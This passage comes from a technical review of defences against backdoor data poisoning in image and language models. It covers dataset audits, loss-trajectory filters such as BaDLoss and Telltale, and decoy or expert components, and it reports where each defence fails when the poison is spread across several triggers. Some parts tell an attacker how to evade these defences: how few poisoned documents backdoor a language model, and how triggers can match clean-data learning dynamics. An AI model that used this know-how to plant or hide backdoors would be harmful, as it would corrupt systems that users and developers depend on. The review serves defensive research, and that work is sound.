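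Alex and colleagues expect both methods to fail because several attacks on one class break the two-cluster and single-direction assumptions. They did not test this separately, and it probably explains only part of the result. With seven randomly targeted attacks and ten classes, any given attack had about a 53% chance of being the only one targeting its class. On GTSRB, with six attacks and 43 classes, the chance was about 89%. When the checkerboard patch was the only attack, Activation Clustering cut its success rate to 0.16% and Spectral Signatures cut it to 0.55%. Yet in the combined GTSRB dataset, the patch succeeded more than 90% of the time against both methods, so something other than a shared class must often contribute to the failures. One possible cause is that training on many attacks changes the activations throughout the network, since the same experiments showed sudden spikes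 in the training loss when several attacks were present.

A fixed removal budget can also be too small. If two attacks of 500 images each target the same CIFAR-10 class, that class has roughly 5,900 images, and removing 15% of them removes about 885. Even a perfect ranking would leave more than 100 poisoned images.

On Imagenette, by contrast, Spectral Signatures did better against the combined attacks than against single ones, so multi-trigger poisoning doesn't always make this audit less effective. But the dimple pattern still succeeded 19% of the time and the sinusoidal stripes 55%, so an attacker would have kept at least one usable trigger.

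### Looking for sparse neighbourhoods

An audit can avoid counting clusters by measuring how far each example is from its neighbours. Huang and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a model that learns to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. CLIP is an attractive target because adding a patch to just 0.01% of the training pairs, about 230 images in their copy of CC3M, was enough for an attack success rate of 100%. Its training data also has no class labels, so methods that work class by class can't be applied directly.

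The defender first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, then compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. The simplest score is the distance from the image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch ($k\text{-dist}$), with $k=16$. Poisoned images cluster together, far from everything else. If the poisoning rate is 0.1%, a batch contains only about two of them, so the sixteenth neighbour of a poisoned image is almost certainly a distant clean image.

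A refinement called the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) divides this distance by the same distance for each of the neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}.$$

Here $q$ is the image under test and $\text{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A score well above 1 means the image is in a much emptier region than its neighbours. A variant called dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data seem to have around that neighbour.

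In theory, dividing the poison among several triggers should help this audit, because it weakens when a batch contains so many similar poisoned images that they become each other's neighbours. With a single patch trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, SLOF's ranking score fell to 63%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Raising $k$ to 256 brought it back to 99.99%. Ten triggers at 1% each would form smaller groups, as long as images with different triggers didn't cluster together. At 1%, the single patch gave a perfect score even with $k=16$.

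Huang and colleagues tested the method on three triggers at once: a patch, a photo filter and a slight warping of the image. The total poisoning rate was 0.1%. The table shows the share of clean pairs that DAO would wrongly flag if the defender set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the poison.

| Triggers | Detector uses ResNet-50 | Detector uses ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Three, one target | 0.20% | 20.80% |
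| Three, several targets | 4.30% | 55.10% |

With a ResNet-50 image encoder and one target, three triggers were about as easy to find as one. The audit worked less well with several targets, as did the model scanners in the previous section, even though this method doesn't compare classes. At a false-positive rate of 4.30%, the defender throws away about 99,000 clean pairs to catch some 2,200 poisoned ones. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), the defender would lose more than half the dataset. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using ResNet-50 for the audit, whatever model the defender plans to train afterwards.

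They then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained. Attack success fell from 79.5% to 0.6% for the three triggers with one target, but only from 74.7% to 15.0% with several targets. If 15.0% is a mean over the three triggers, one of them could still be working 45% of the time. That trigger would most likely be the photo filter, because it was the hardest to remove when used alone, with attack success remaining at 9.6%. Adding a training objective that compares images with similar images reduced attack success with several targets to 0.2%.

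Filtering seemed to do little harm to accuracy. With several targets, accuracy on ImageNet without task-specific training was 16.2% before filtering and 16.4% after, though a small loss would be hard to see in models this weak. With a simple classifier trained on top of each model's features, average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 57.8% to 56.7% with several targets and from 57.3% to 54.2% with one.

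Detection takes about 15 minutes for millions of pairs on four high-end graphics processors. Training the throwaway model takes around 100 additional processor-hours.

The density audit also found an apparent backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. The highest-scoring images in CC3M included near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, which appeared 798 times with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from them, and it steered their own model to that caption on 92% of test images. It worked 99% of the time on a public model that other people had trained on a larger dataset. The same procedure aimed at an ordinary class, the great white shark, reached only 45% and 13% in two attempts, so the cake appears to be a real backdoor. A simple count of repeated captions might have found it too, and takes little enough compute to run before any of the methods that need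 a trained model. The case also shows how unclear the distinction is between a trigger and an ordinary feature of the data, which a formal result discussed later makes precise.

### Recognising triggers the defender already knows

A dataset audit can check each image against a library of known triggers. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger–Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) presents DBOM, a model that identifies which known trigger an image contains, if any, and which object it shows. To train DBOM, the defender adds triggers from the library to copies of clean images. With six triggers and a "no trigger" option, there are 70 possible trigger-object pairs for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 301 for the 43 classes of GTSRB.

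DBOM is built on a CLIP model whose weights stay fixed. Given an image, it retrieves two learned vectors from a small store, one meant to represent the trigger and the other the object, and a training penalty discourages the two from resembling each other. It then compares the image's features $f_v$ with a representation $f_{t,o}$ of each pair of trigger $t$ and object $o$:

$$p(t,o\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f_v\cdot f_{t,o})}{\sum_{t',o'}\exp(f_v\cdot f_{t',o'})}.$$

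DBOM picks the trigger-object pair with the highest probability. Because it learns triggers and objects separately, it can recognise a familiar trigger on an object it hasn't seen that trigger on before. On such new pairs, it was 97.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% on GTSRB. This helps against an attacker who moves a trigger from stop signs to yield signs. DBOM can also handle several triggers in one dataset, because it tests each image against all of them.

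Stein and colleagues also measured recall, the share of poisoned images that an audit catches, with all six triggers in the data. At poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, DBOM's recall was between 95.5% and 98.8%. Deep k-NN, an older method that compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, caught between 65% and 89%. DBOM had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained on all six triggers.

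The main weakness of the evidence is that every trigger in the test was in the defender's library, so the results don't show whether DBOM can detect a new one. Stein and colleagues leave discovering new triggers to future work. They also did not retrain a model on the cleaned data, so the effect on attack success is unknown. The test used high poisoning rates, from 5% to 15%. Stein and colleagues describe these rates as common in web-scraped data, but Huang and colleagues consider poisoning even 5% of a web-scale dataset highly unlikely because of the cost. DBOM is best seen as a quick check for known triggers, run alongside an audit that doesn't require knowing the trigger.

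### Having a language model read the examples

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a defender can use a language model to check whether the answer in every example suits the input. This check can catch a poisoned example without detecting the trigger if the answer is visibly wrong, as with the favourable film reviews labelled "negative". Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data with harmful requests, a trigger phrase and answers that complied. A model instructed to flag harmful answers could catch these without identifying the phrase as a trigger.

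The reviewer judges each example separately, so the number of triggers and how the attackers have distributed them shouldn't matter. But the method depends on the poison being visible within a single example. It would probably do badly where the label is correct and only the input has been altered, or where the unwanted behaviour looks normal in isolation. For example, a document that changes from English to German halfway through, like those in another of Souly and colleagues' experiments, could be an ordinary bilingual page. Accidental labelling mistakes will also cause false alarms, and an attacker can write text designed to influence the reviewer.

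A defender can estimate the reviewer's recall by planting poisoned examples with several kinds of trigger and target, then counting how many the reviewer flags. The estimate will be too high if real attackers are more inventive than the defender.

### What 95% recall leaves behind

An audit that catches 95% of the poisoned images does better than most of those above do when the defender doesn't know the triggers, but it can still leave poisoned images for every trigger. Suppose a set of 50,000 images contains 5,000 poisoned ones, divided equally among ten triggers. The audit catches 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly removes 5% of the clean ones. The defender loses 2,250 clean images and is left with 42,750, plus 250 poisoned ones. If the audit misses every trigger equally often, 25 poisoned images remain for each.

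In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues tested that number, 25 images per trigger, in the full CIFAR-10 set. Mean attack success was 63.99% under all-to-one labelling, 15.39% under all-to-all and 41.16% under all-to-random. Applying these figures to a filtered dataset is an inference, because they poisoned the data at that rate from the start and did not audit it. The filtered set is also slightly smaller, and the images that an audit misses may be unusual. Still, the figures suggest that an audit with 95% recall can leave a working backdoor, at least when all the triggers share a target.

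The assumption of equal misses is also too optimistic, because the examples that an audit's signal misses will tend to have the same trigger. In the worst case, the audit removes nine triggers completely, but all 250 remaining poisoned images carry the tenth, which has lost only half of its original 500. Under all-to-one labelling, even the weakest trigger in the study succeeded 46% of the time with 50 images and at least 94% with 500, so one with 250 would probably still work well.

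Even an audit with 98% recall can leave enough poisoned images to implant a backdoor. If the missed images are spread evenly across the triggers, ten remain for each, which was enough for the Dynamic trigger to work under all-to-one labelling. A defender should therefore measure an audit's recall for each kind of trigger and count the poisoned images it leaves.

### When 250 documents are enough

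Counting the poisoned examples that survive an audit matters even more for language models. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model in pretraining was nearly constant, and they saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A defender therefore can't rely on adding clean data to dilute the poison.

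If an attacker plants 250 documents for the gibberish backdoor, the defender would need to catch 60% of them to get down to 100, the number at which the attack failed; with 2,500 documents, the defender would need to catch 96%. With several triggers, the defender would presumably have to get down to 100 documents for each. Ten triggers with 250 documents apiece would make up about 0.0016% of the largest model's training text. However, Souly and colleagues put only one backdoor in each model, so the threshold may be different with ten. They also caution that more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents, and they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

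The harder requirement is limiting false alarms. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If clean documents were about as long, the dataset held about 155 million of them. An audit that wrongly flags just 0.1% of these produces 155,000 false alarms for 250 poisoned documents. That is too many to check by hand, but deleting them automatically would remove only about a thousandth of the data. At this scale, the defender must be willing to delete whatever the audit flags without reading it.

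The CLIP experiments give some reason to think such an audit is possible. When only 0.01% of pairs carried a trigger patch, DAO could catch 95% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 0.28% of the clean ones. But this result involved a single, conspicuous image trigger, and the method requires a model already trained on the suspect data, which costs much more for a language model than for CLIP.

Some poison may escape any search for suspicious content. Souly and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who used optimised training text to teach a language model a response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the data, so a reviewer searching for either would find nothing.

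## Separating poisoned examples during training

An audit usually examines examples at one moment, using the activations of a trained model. A defender who runs the training can also record how the model's loss on each example changes from epoch to epoch. The loss, which training reduces, is high when the model gives an example's label a low probability. If the loss changes differently on poisoned examples than on clean ones, the defender can remove the poisoned examples without knowing what the trigger looks like. Another approach leaves the poisoned examples in the data and adds a disposable component to the model to learn the triggers so that the rest of the model doesn't.

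### Examples that the model learns too early

Much later work starts from Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Yige Li and colleagues introduced in 2021. ABL assumes that a model learns a trigger sooner than it learns what a cat or a truck looks like, so poisoned examples should have the lowest losses early in training. The defender trains for about 20 epochs and isolates the examples with the lowest losses, usually 1% of the dataset. Training then continues in a way that lowers the loss on the remaining data $\mathcal{D}_r$ and raises it on the isolated set $\mathcal{D}_i$:

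$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The second term makes the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the target label. The defender therefore needs to find only a sample of the poisoned examples, but if there are several triggers, the sample has to include examples of each. A 1% sample of CIFAR-10's training data is 500 images. If ten triggers have 500 images each and the model learns one trigger much faster than the others, all 500 sampled images can contain that trigger. The defender then treats the other 4,500 poisoned images as clean, and the model keeps learning from them.

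The third version of *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, from November 2024, tests ABL on a ResNet-18 with ten triggers and 500 images per trigger. Under all-to-one labelling, attack success fell to 1.15% or less for three triggers, was 33% for the single-pixel trigger, and stayed above 60% for the other six. Two of the three triggers that ABL removed were the checkerboard patch and a nearly identical altered copy, so ABL effectively removed only two distinct patterns.

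Results for single triggers suggest how much of this failure is due to crowding. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ABL on the same kind of network with one trigger in 10% of the images. The success rate of a pattern blended over the image fell to 7.04%, compared with 72.41% when it was one of ten triggers. For WaNet, which slightly warps the image, the rates were 19.93% and 75.86%. Crowding could explain both differences, but a trigger used alone also appeared in ten times as many images, which may have made it faster to learn. The Dynamic trigger's success rate stayed high in both cases, at 94.21% alone and 91.95% in the mixture, so ABL must fail against it for another reason.

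Under all-to-all labelling, ABL seems to have damaged the model without removing the backdoors. Mean attack success fell by about a third, from 80.9% to 54.9%, but clean accuracy fell by almost the same proportion, from 89.3% to 62.4%. Since an all-to-all attack depends on the model recognising the true class, the loss of accuracy could explain nearly all of the drop in attack success. Li and colleagues suggest that backdoor and clean features are so intertwined in these models that unlearning one harms the other.

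Isolating more examples doesn't solve the problem. Alex and colleagues found the unlearning step unstable, so they removed the 15% of examples with the lowest losses and retrained from scratch. Only 8% to 10% of each dataset was poisoned. Yet on GTSRB, the checkerboard patch still succeeded 92.83% of the time when all six attacks were present, compared with 1.97% when it was the only trigger. The removed 15% could have included every poisoned image, so many clean images must have had lower losses than poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, some triggers succeeded less often in the combined dataset than alone. The frequency pattern's success rate was 98.68% alone and 14.92% in the combined dataset.

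A low early loss is also an unreliable sign of poisoning because models learn some triggers more slowly than clean images. In the combined CIFAR-10 dataset, images with the single-pixel trigger had higher losses than clean images throughout the recorded training. The random-noise trigger is harder to learn than clean images at low poisoning rates and easier at high ones. Gao, Peng and colleagues found in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (NDSS 2025) that poisoned examples often had higher losses than clean ones when a trigger worked only on one source class. With the optimised Narcissus trigger in 0.05% of the images, poisoned examples had higher losses than clean ones throughout a 400-epoch run.

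### Comparing whole loss trajectories

Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics) to flag examples that the model learns in any unusual way, whether quickly, slowly or unevenly. The procedure has five steps.

1. The defender puts 250 examples known to be clean into the training set.
2. The defender trains a model for 30% of the planned number of epochs and records the loss on every example at the end of each epoch. This takes 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 75 on Imagenette.
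3. For each remaining example, the defender finds the 50 trusted examples with the most similar loss trajectories and computes a score from the distances to them.
4. The defender removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores.
5. The defender trains a new model from scratch on what is left.

If $s_i$ is the list of losses for example $i$, and $\text{NN}_{50}(s_i)$ is the set of the 50 nearest trusted trajectories, the score is

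$$a_i=\sum_{g\in \text{NN}_{50}(s_i)}\ln\big(\lVert s_i-g\rVert_2+\epsilon\big),$$

where $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ prevents the logarithm of zero. Alex and colleagues write this as proportional to the probability that the example is poisoned, but the method uses only the ranking.

An invented example with three epochs shows how BaDLoss differs from ABL. A typical clean image has losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. An image with a trigger that the model learns quickly has losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0, and one with a trigger that it learns slowly has 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9. The poisoned images are almost equally far from the clean trajectory, at distances of 1.82 and 1.81, so BaDLoss would rank both as suspicious. ABL, which searches for low losses, would find only the first.

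BaDLoss skips any epoch in which the average loss is more than twice the average over the last three epochs it kept, so that the loss spikes mentioned earlier don't distort the distances. The stored trajectories for 1.2 million ImageNet images over 15 epochs take up only 72 megabytes. The main overhead is the extra training, which amounts to 30% of a normal run.

The table shows the results with all attacks present, in percent. The last column gives the trigger that still worked best after the defence.

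| Dataset | Mean attack success | Clean accuracy | Highest remaining attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12 → 7.98 | 91.76 → 88.43 | 33.52 (stripes) |
| GTSRB | 89.24 → 10.29 | 97.09 → 94.75 | 49.32 (frequency pattern) |
| Imagenette | 72.81 → 19.17 | 90.85 → 85.58 | 53.18 (stripes) |
| ImageNet-1k | 88.57 → 15.61 | 57.99 → 54.49 | 46.00 (stripes) |

ImageNet-1k is the full collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and the attackers had altered only 0.28% of the images. Accuracy on this dataset is low partly because training lasted only 50 epochs.

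On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, BaDLoss did far better than any other defence that kept clean accuracy close to normal. The next best of these on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures, left a mean attack success of 46.36%. BaDLoss's lead was much smaller on Imagenette. There, Cognitive Distillation, which looks for images where the model's output depends on an unusually small region, left a mean attack success of 24.68% with higher clean accuracy than BaDLoss. Its strongest remaining trigger was also slightly weaker than BaDLoss's. Alex and colleagues suggest that loss trajectories vary more on small datasets like Imagenette, which has about 9,500 training images.

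The stripe trigger survived BaDLoss best on three of the four datasets. The attacker adds stripes only to images that already belong to the target class, so the labels are correct and the model can learn these images as it learns clean ones. Their loss trajectories are therefore likely to resemble those of clean images. On GTSRB, however, BaDLoss cut the stripe attack's success rate from 49.36% to 1.75%.

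Using several triggers doesn't consistently weaken BaDLoss. On GTSRB, mean attack success after the defence fell from 32.70% for single attacks to 10.29% for all of them together. It rose from 4.02% to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.05% to 19.17% on Imagenette.

The CIFAR-10 result is also less certain than it appears. A second table in the same paper, which varies the share of images removed, gives a mean attack success rate of 11.35% at 40% removal, compared with 7.98% in the first table. Almost all of the difference comes from the random-noise trigger, which has a success rate of 29.69% in the second table and 6.16% in the first. This trigger's success rate after the defence also ranged from 3% to 78% across three ResNets of different depths. BaDLoss may not stop it in a given run, so a defender should repeat the test several times.

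### The clean data that BaDLoss discards

Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, but removing the top 10% of BaDLoss's ranking left mean attack success at 82.24%. It fell to 60.24% when Alex and colleagues removed 20% of the images and to 33.25% when they removed 30%. BaDLoss evidently ranks many clean images above poisoned ones, so it has to remove many clean images to catch most of the poisoned ones. Removing 40% of CIFAR-10 means discarding at least 16,000 of its roughly 46,000 clean images.

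Alex and colleagues chose the 40% threshold on CIFAR-10 by looking at the attacks' success rates, which a real defender couldn't do. They then used it unchanged on GTSRB and Imagenette, so the results there are a fairer test. A defender also has to decide how much to remove without knowing whether the data contains any poison. At the default setting, BaDLoss discards 40% of a dataset even if none of it is poisoned.

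Rare classes lose a larger share of their clean images than common ones. In GTSRB, BaDLoss rejected 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of the classes, which averaged 1,298 images each. In the smallest tenth, which averaged 140 images, it rejected 52.5%, leaving about 67 per class. Overall clean accuracy stayed at 94.75%, but accuracy on rare signs could have dropped a lot without changing that figure much.

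Accuracy may suffer on the rare classes because few of the trusted examples come from them. If the defender drew the 250 trusted images at random, a class with 140 images would supply only about one. Alex and colleagues suggest including a minimum number of trusted images from every class, but they have not tested whether this helps. A defender should at least check clean accuracy for each class before using the retrained model.

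BaDLoss rejected 95.1% of the poisoned images in GTSRB, but the frequency-pattern trigger still worked about half the time. This is consistent with the earlier estimate for an audit with 95% recall.

### Trajectories after the loss has settled

Gao and colleagues propose a filter called Telltale that removes far fewer clean examples and needs no trusted set. It discards the early part of each trajectory, on which ABL depends, and keeps only the epochs after the validation loss has levelled off. For a checkerboard-style patch on CIFAR-10, these were epochs 93 to 120. A small neural network then compresses each trajectory to reduce noise, and a Fourier transform converts the result into the amplitudes and phases of its component frequencies. Finally, the DBSCAN algorithm clusters the examples by density, and the filter treats those outside the main cluster as suspicious.

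On CIFAR-10, Telltale caught between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned images for four kinds of trigger and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. It caught 96% (24 out of 25) of the images with the Narcissus trigger. On a version of GTSRB with a backdoor that worked only on one source class, it caught 99.15% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.18% of the clean ones. Telltale also works on models that predict a number instead of a class, because they still have a loss for every example. On photographs labelled with people's ages, it caught all the poisoned images.

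Each step of the procedure matters. Without the Fourier transform, the filter caught 83.30% of the poisoned images and flagged 40.10% of the clean ones. Using the full trajectory instead of the last part reduced the detection rate for Narcissus from 96% to 84%. DBSCAN is important because it doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with k-means set to find two groups, the filter flagged about half of a clean dataset, compared with 1.24% for DBSCAN.

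Letting the number of groups vary should also help against several triggers, since the poisoned examples could form several small groups outside the main one. But each of these experiments used a single trigger, and the figures are detection rates, not attack success rates after retraining, so they are not directly comparable with those for BaDLoss. Telltale missed 67 WaNet images, but the backdoored model failed to assign 40 of them to the target class, so the number of misses may overstate the harm.

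### Letting a disposable component learn the triggers

A filter has to identify the poisoned examples, and even a good one usually misses some. Causal Backdoor Defense (CBD), which Zaixi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to keep the final model from learning from the poisoned examples. The defender briefly trains a weak classifier, expecting it to learn the backdoor more than the clean task. The defender then trains the final model with a weighted classification loss, while a small additional network pushes it to rely on different information than the weak classifier does. The defender deploys only the final model.

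Alex and colleagues tested CBD against their combined attacks. It reduced mean attack success to 15.06% on CIFAR-10 and 9.66% on GTSRB, but clean accuracy fell to 70.84% and 71.98%. On Imagenette, the stripes still succeeded 98.33% of the time. This is probably because the weak classifier learns some ordinary features but doesn't learn all of the triggers early. The real model can then learn the triggers that the weak one missed and lose some of the clean features it needs.

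CBD can fail even against a single trigger. In single-trigger tests by Zhu and colleagues on ResNet-18, it kept clean accuracy at 84.67% on average and reduced the attack success rate of a simple patch to 2.13%, but WaNet still succeeded 79.71% of the time.

### Several shallow models for text

Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, use several disposable components, since triggers in text can range from a rare word to a style of writing. Their method, Nested Product of Experts (NPoE), trains a main language model alongside four shallow ones, called experts. For input $i$, expert $j$ gives the labels probabilities $b_i^j$, and a small gating network gives the expert a weight $g_i^j$. The weights add up to 1. The method combines the experts as

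$$q_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_i^j\log b_i^j,$$

and combines the result with the main model's probabilities $r_i$:

$$p_i=\text{softmax}\big(\log r_i+\beta q_i\big).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the influence of the experts. Training minimises

$$L=\text{CE}(p_i)+\alpha\,\text{KL}(r_i^1,r_i^2).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, applied to the combined prediction. The second term reduces the effect of wrong labels by making the main model give similar predictions when it processes the same text twice with different random units switched off.

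The combined prediction protects the main model because the training signal it receives for an example's assigned label is proportional to $1-p_{i,y}$, where $p_{i,y}$ is the combined probability of that label. Suppose there are two labels, $\beta=1$, the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the experts detect a trigger and give the attacker's label a probability of 0.99. The combined probability of the attacker's label is also 0.99, so the main model receives a signal of only 0.01 and learns little from the example. Without the experts, the signal would be 0.5, fifty times as strong. The defender discards the experts after training.

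Before this joint training, the defender teaches each expert to recognise one type of trigger. The defender does this by altering some of the texts in a small clean set, either inserting rare words or a fixed sentence, or rewriting the texts with a particular sentence structure or writing style. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's exact trigger, but must guess its type.

Graf and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, offensive posts and questions sorted into six types. The three-trigger mixture used rare words, a fixed sentence and a sentence structure, and the four-trigger mixture added a writing style. The table compares NPoE with an earlier method that uses one shallow model, and with a model trained on clean data. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

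| Task | Triggers | No defence | One shallow model | Four experts, not pre-trained | Four experts, pre-trained | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3 | 94.8 | 34.6 | 19.7 | 26.0 | 17.5 |
| Offensive posts | 3 | 98.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Questions | 3 | 100.0 | 14.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Film reviews | 4 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 69.0 | 44.7 | 16.8 |
| Offensive posts | 4 | 90.8 | 51.1 | 34.9 | 43.6 | 1.0 |
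| Questions | 4 | 86.2 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 10.8 | 6.4 |

Clean accuracy with NPoE was about the same as without a defence, or higher, but a substantial backdoor remained on two of the three tasks when the poison mixed four triggers. On the offensive posts, NPoE reduced the success rate to 0.6% when the style trigger was used alone and to 1.5% when the other three were used together, but with all four the attack still succeeded 43.6% of the time. These rates pool the triggered texts in proportion to each trigger's share of the poison, and the style trigger accounts for a third of the four-trigger pool. Even if it always worked, it could explain a success rate of only about 33%, so at least one other trigger must have worked too.

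Several triggers can also mislead a defender who is choosing NPoE's settings. To tune them without knowing the attack, the defender collects training examples on which the experts are confident and the main model is not, and treats these as probably poisoned. If the experts have learned only one trigger, the collection includes only examples with that trigger, and the defence appears to work well. Graf and colleagues therefore also compare how many examples each setting flags, since an unusually low number suggests that the experts have missed a trigger.

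### A decoy branch inside the network

Zhu and colleagues add a shallow decoy branch to an image network before training and remove it afterwards. The decoy connects the input to the final classifier through two or three simple layers, in parallel with the main branch, which runs through the full network. They expected the decoy to learn triggers first because a trigger is a simple, repeated pattern, and their measurements support this. At the start, both branches received about equally strong training signals. Within six epochs, the signal from images carrying a simple patch was more than 20 times as strong in the decoy as in the main branch, while for clean images the ratio stayed near 1.

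This advantage is temporary, since the main branch eventually learns the triggers as well. The training objective therefore has to keep the branches apart. If $P_m$ and $P_d$ are the predictions of the main branch and the decoy, the network's prediction is

$$P=w_mP_m+w_dP_d,\qquad w_m=\frac{E(P_m)}{E(P_m)+E(P_d)},\quad w_d=1-w_m,$$

where $E$ is the entropy of a prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The less certain branch gets more weight, which gives the main branch a chance to learn easy clean images that the decoy has already learned. After one epoch of ordinary training, the network minimises the average over the training examples of

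$$\ell(P,y)+\cos(F_m,F_d)-\alpha\lVert P_m-P_d\rVert_2+\cos(F_m,c_d^y)+\cos(F_d,c_m^y)-\cos(F_d,c_d^y).$$

$F_m$ and $F_d$ are the features that the branches compute, and $c_m^y$ and $c_d^y$ are each branch's average features for label $y$ in the previous epoch. The first term rewards a correct combined prediction. The next two push the branches towards different features and different predictions. The fourth and fifth terms push each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and the last keeps the decoy close to what it learned itself in that epoch.

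On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with ten attacks used one at a time, mean attack success fell from 94.54% to 0.44%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.50% to 93.44%. With five attacks on CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 96.18% to 0.01%. Training took about 27% longer than usual. Because the method keeps all of the data, it seems to reduce accuracy on rare classes less than BaDLoss does. Average accuracy in nine rare GTSRB classes was 88.53%, compared with 88.95% for a model trained on clean data, although accuracy fell by five to seven points in three of them.

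An attack success rate of zero is below the baseline for a clean model, and it may mean that the main branch has learned to avoid the target label whenever the trigger is present, rather than to ignore the trigger. This can happen because the objective rewards the main branch for disagreeing with the decoy. In one case that Zhu and colleagues examined, the decoy gave a poisoned image the target label, and the main branch confidently gave it a different wrong label. The attack success rate doesn't count such errors, so a defender should also measure how often the model classifies triggered images correctly.

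The weight $\alpha$ is also hard to choose. On GTSRB, some attacks survived until it reached 2, but on CIFAR-10, raising it above 1 let the stripe trigger work again. A defender who doesn't know the triggers can't tell whether $\alpha$ is too low or too high.

### Whether capacity must grow with the number of triggers

The text experiments partly support the idea that a shallow component, which can learn only so much, needs more capacity as the number of triggers grows. On film reviews, Graf and colleagues found that the defence improved with more experts and slightly with deeper ones. They chose four experts because these already doubled the resources needed for training. But adding experts did not always help much on its own. For questions with four triggers, replacing one shallow model with four reduced attack success only from 85.2% to 70.2%, and pre-training the experts then reduced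 it to 10.8%. On film reviews with four triggers, four experts without pre-training did worse than one shallow model.

The image experiments show that giving the decoy too much capacity can also cause failure. Zhu and colleagues tried decoys with one, two and three blocks of layers in a small network on CIFAR-10. The simple patch succeeded 0% of the time with all three sizes. WaNet succeeded 81.71% of the time with one block, 1.33% with two and 80.41% with three. The Dynamic trigger followed the same pattern, at 86.34%, 1.06% and 65.16%. The smallest decoy can't learn these triggers reliably. With three blocks, the decoy learns them so well that its predictions become very certain, and the weighting rule then directs the poisoned images to the main branch.

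The decoy's capacity probably has to match the complexity of the triggers more than their number. One decoy might learn ten small patches, while a patch and a subtle warp could need two decoys of different sizes. Graf and colleagues suggest experts of different depths for the same reason, but leave this to future work. Zhu and colleagues tested each attack separately, so there is no direct evidence on whether one decoy can handle several triggers at once.

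All-to-all labelling would be harder for either design to defend against, because a component too shallow to recognise an example's true class could not learn the backdoor. Both sets of experiments used a single target label.

### Triggers that models learn at the speed of clean data

All of these defences would be weaker against a trigger that the model learns in the same way as clean examples. ABL would have no basis for isolating such examples, and it already fails against triggers that the model learns more slowly. BaDLoss is harder to evade because the attacker has to match the loss of clean examples over many epochs rather than at just one. In the combined CIFAR-10 dataset, the loss trajectories for the checkerboard patch were fairly close to the clean ones, yet BaDLoss still reduced the patch's success rate to 1.71%. But an exact match would, by definition, defeat the method. Telltale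 has the same limit in principle, but the attacker would have to imitate the small fluctuations that remain after the loss has settled.

Alex and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that designing such an attack would take too many training runs to be practical. They did not test one. Their argument is reasonable for very large models but weak for small ones. Training an undefended CIFAR-10 model took Zhu and colleagues about 18 minutes on one graphics card. The attacker may not need a specially designed trigger, because the poisoning rate also affects how fast a model learns an existing one. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may work poorly if an attacker chooses a rate at which the poisoned examples behave like clean ones.

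CBD would probably fail as well, since nothing would make its weak classifier learn the trigger before the clean task. NPoE depends less on how quickly a trigger is learned, because its experts have already been trained on known types. It might still catch a slowly learned trigger of a familiar type, but the main model would be vulnerable to an unfamiliar one. Graf and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the defence.

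Zhu and colleagues tested their decoy against three versions of an adaptive attack. Each used a substitute model to optimise small changes to the poisoned images. One version made the model uncertain about the poisoned images so that it would learn them more slowly. Another made the images hard for the decoy to learn, and the third made their features resemble those of clean images.

| Aim of the attack | Attack success before the defence | Attack success with the decoy |
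|---|---|---|
| Slower learning | 99.99% | 0% |
| Keeping the trigger out of the decoy | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Features like those of clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

These results are encouraging, but they show only that these particular attacks failed, not that the decoy stopped them. Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to the optimised changes not transferring well to a newly trained model. If so, the attacks might also have failed against a new model with no defence. The figures before the defence don't rule this out, because they appear to come from the substitute model, which the attacker had trained together with the changes. The test needed a control model trained normally from scratch on the same poisoned images.

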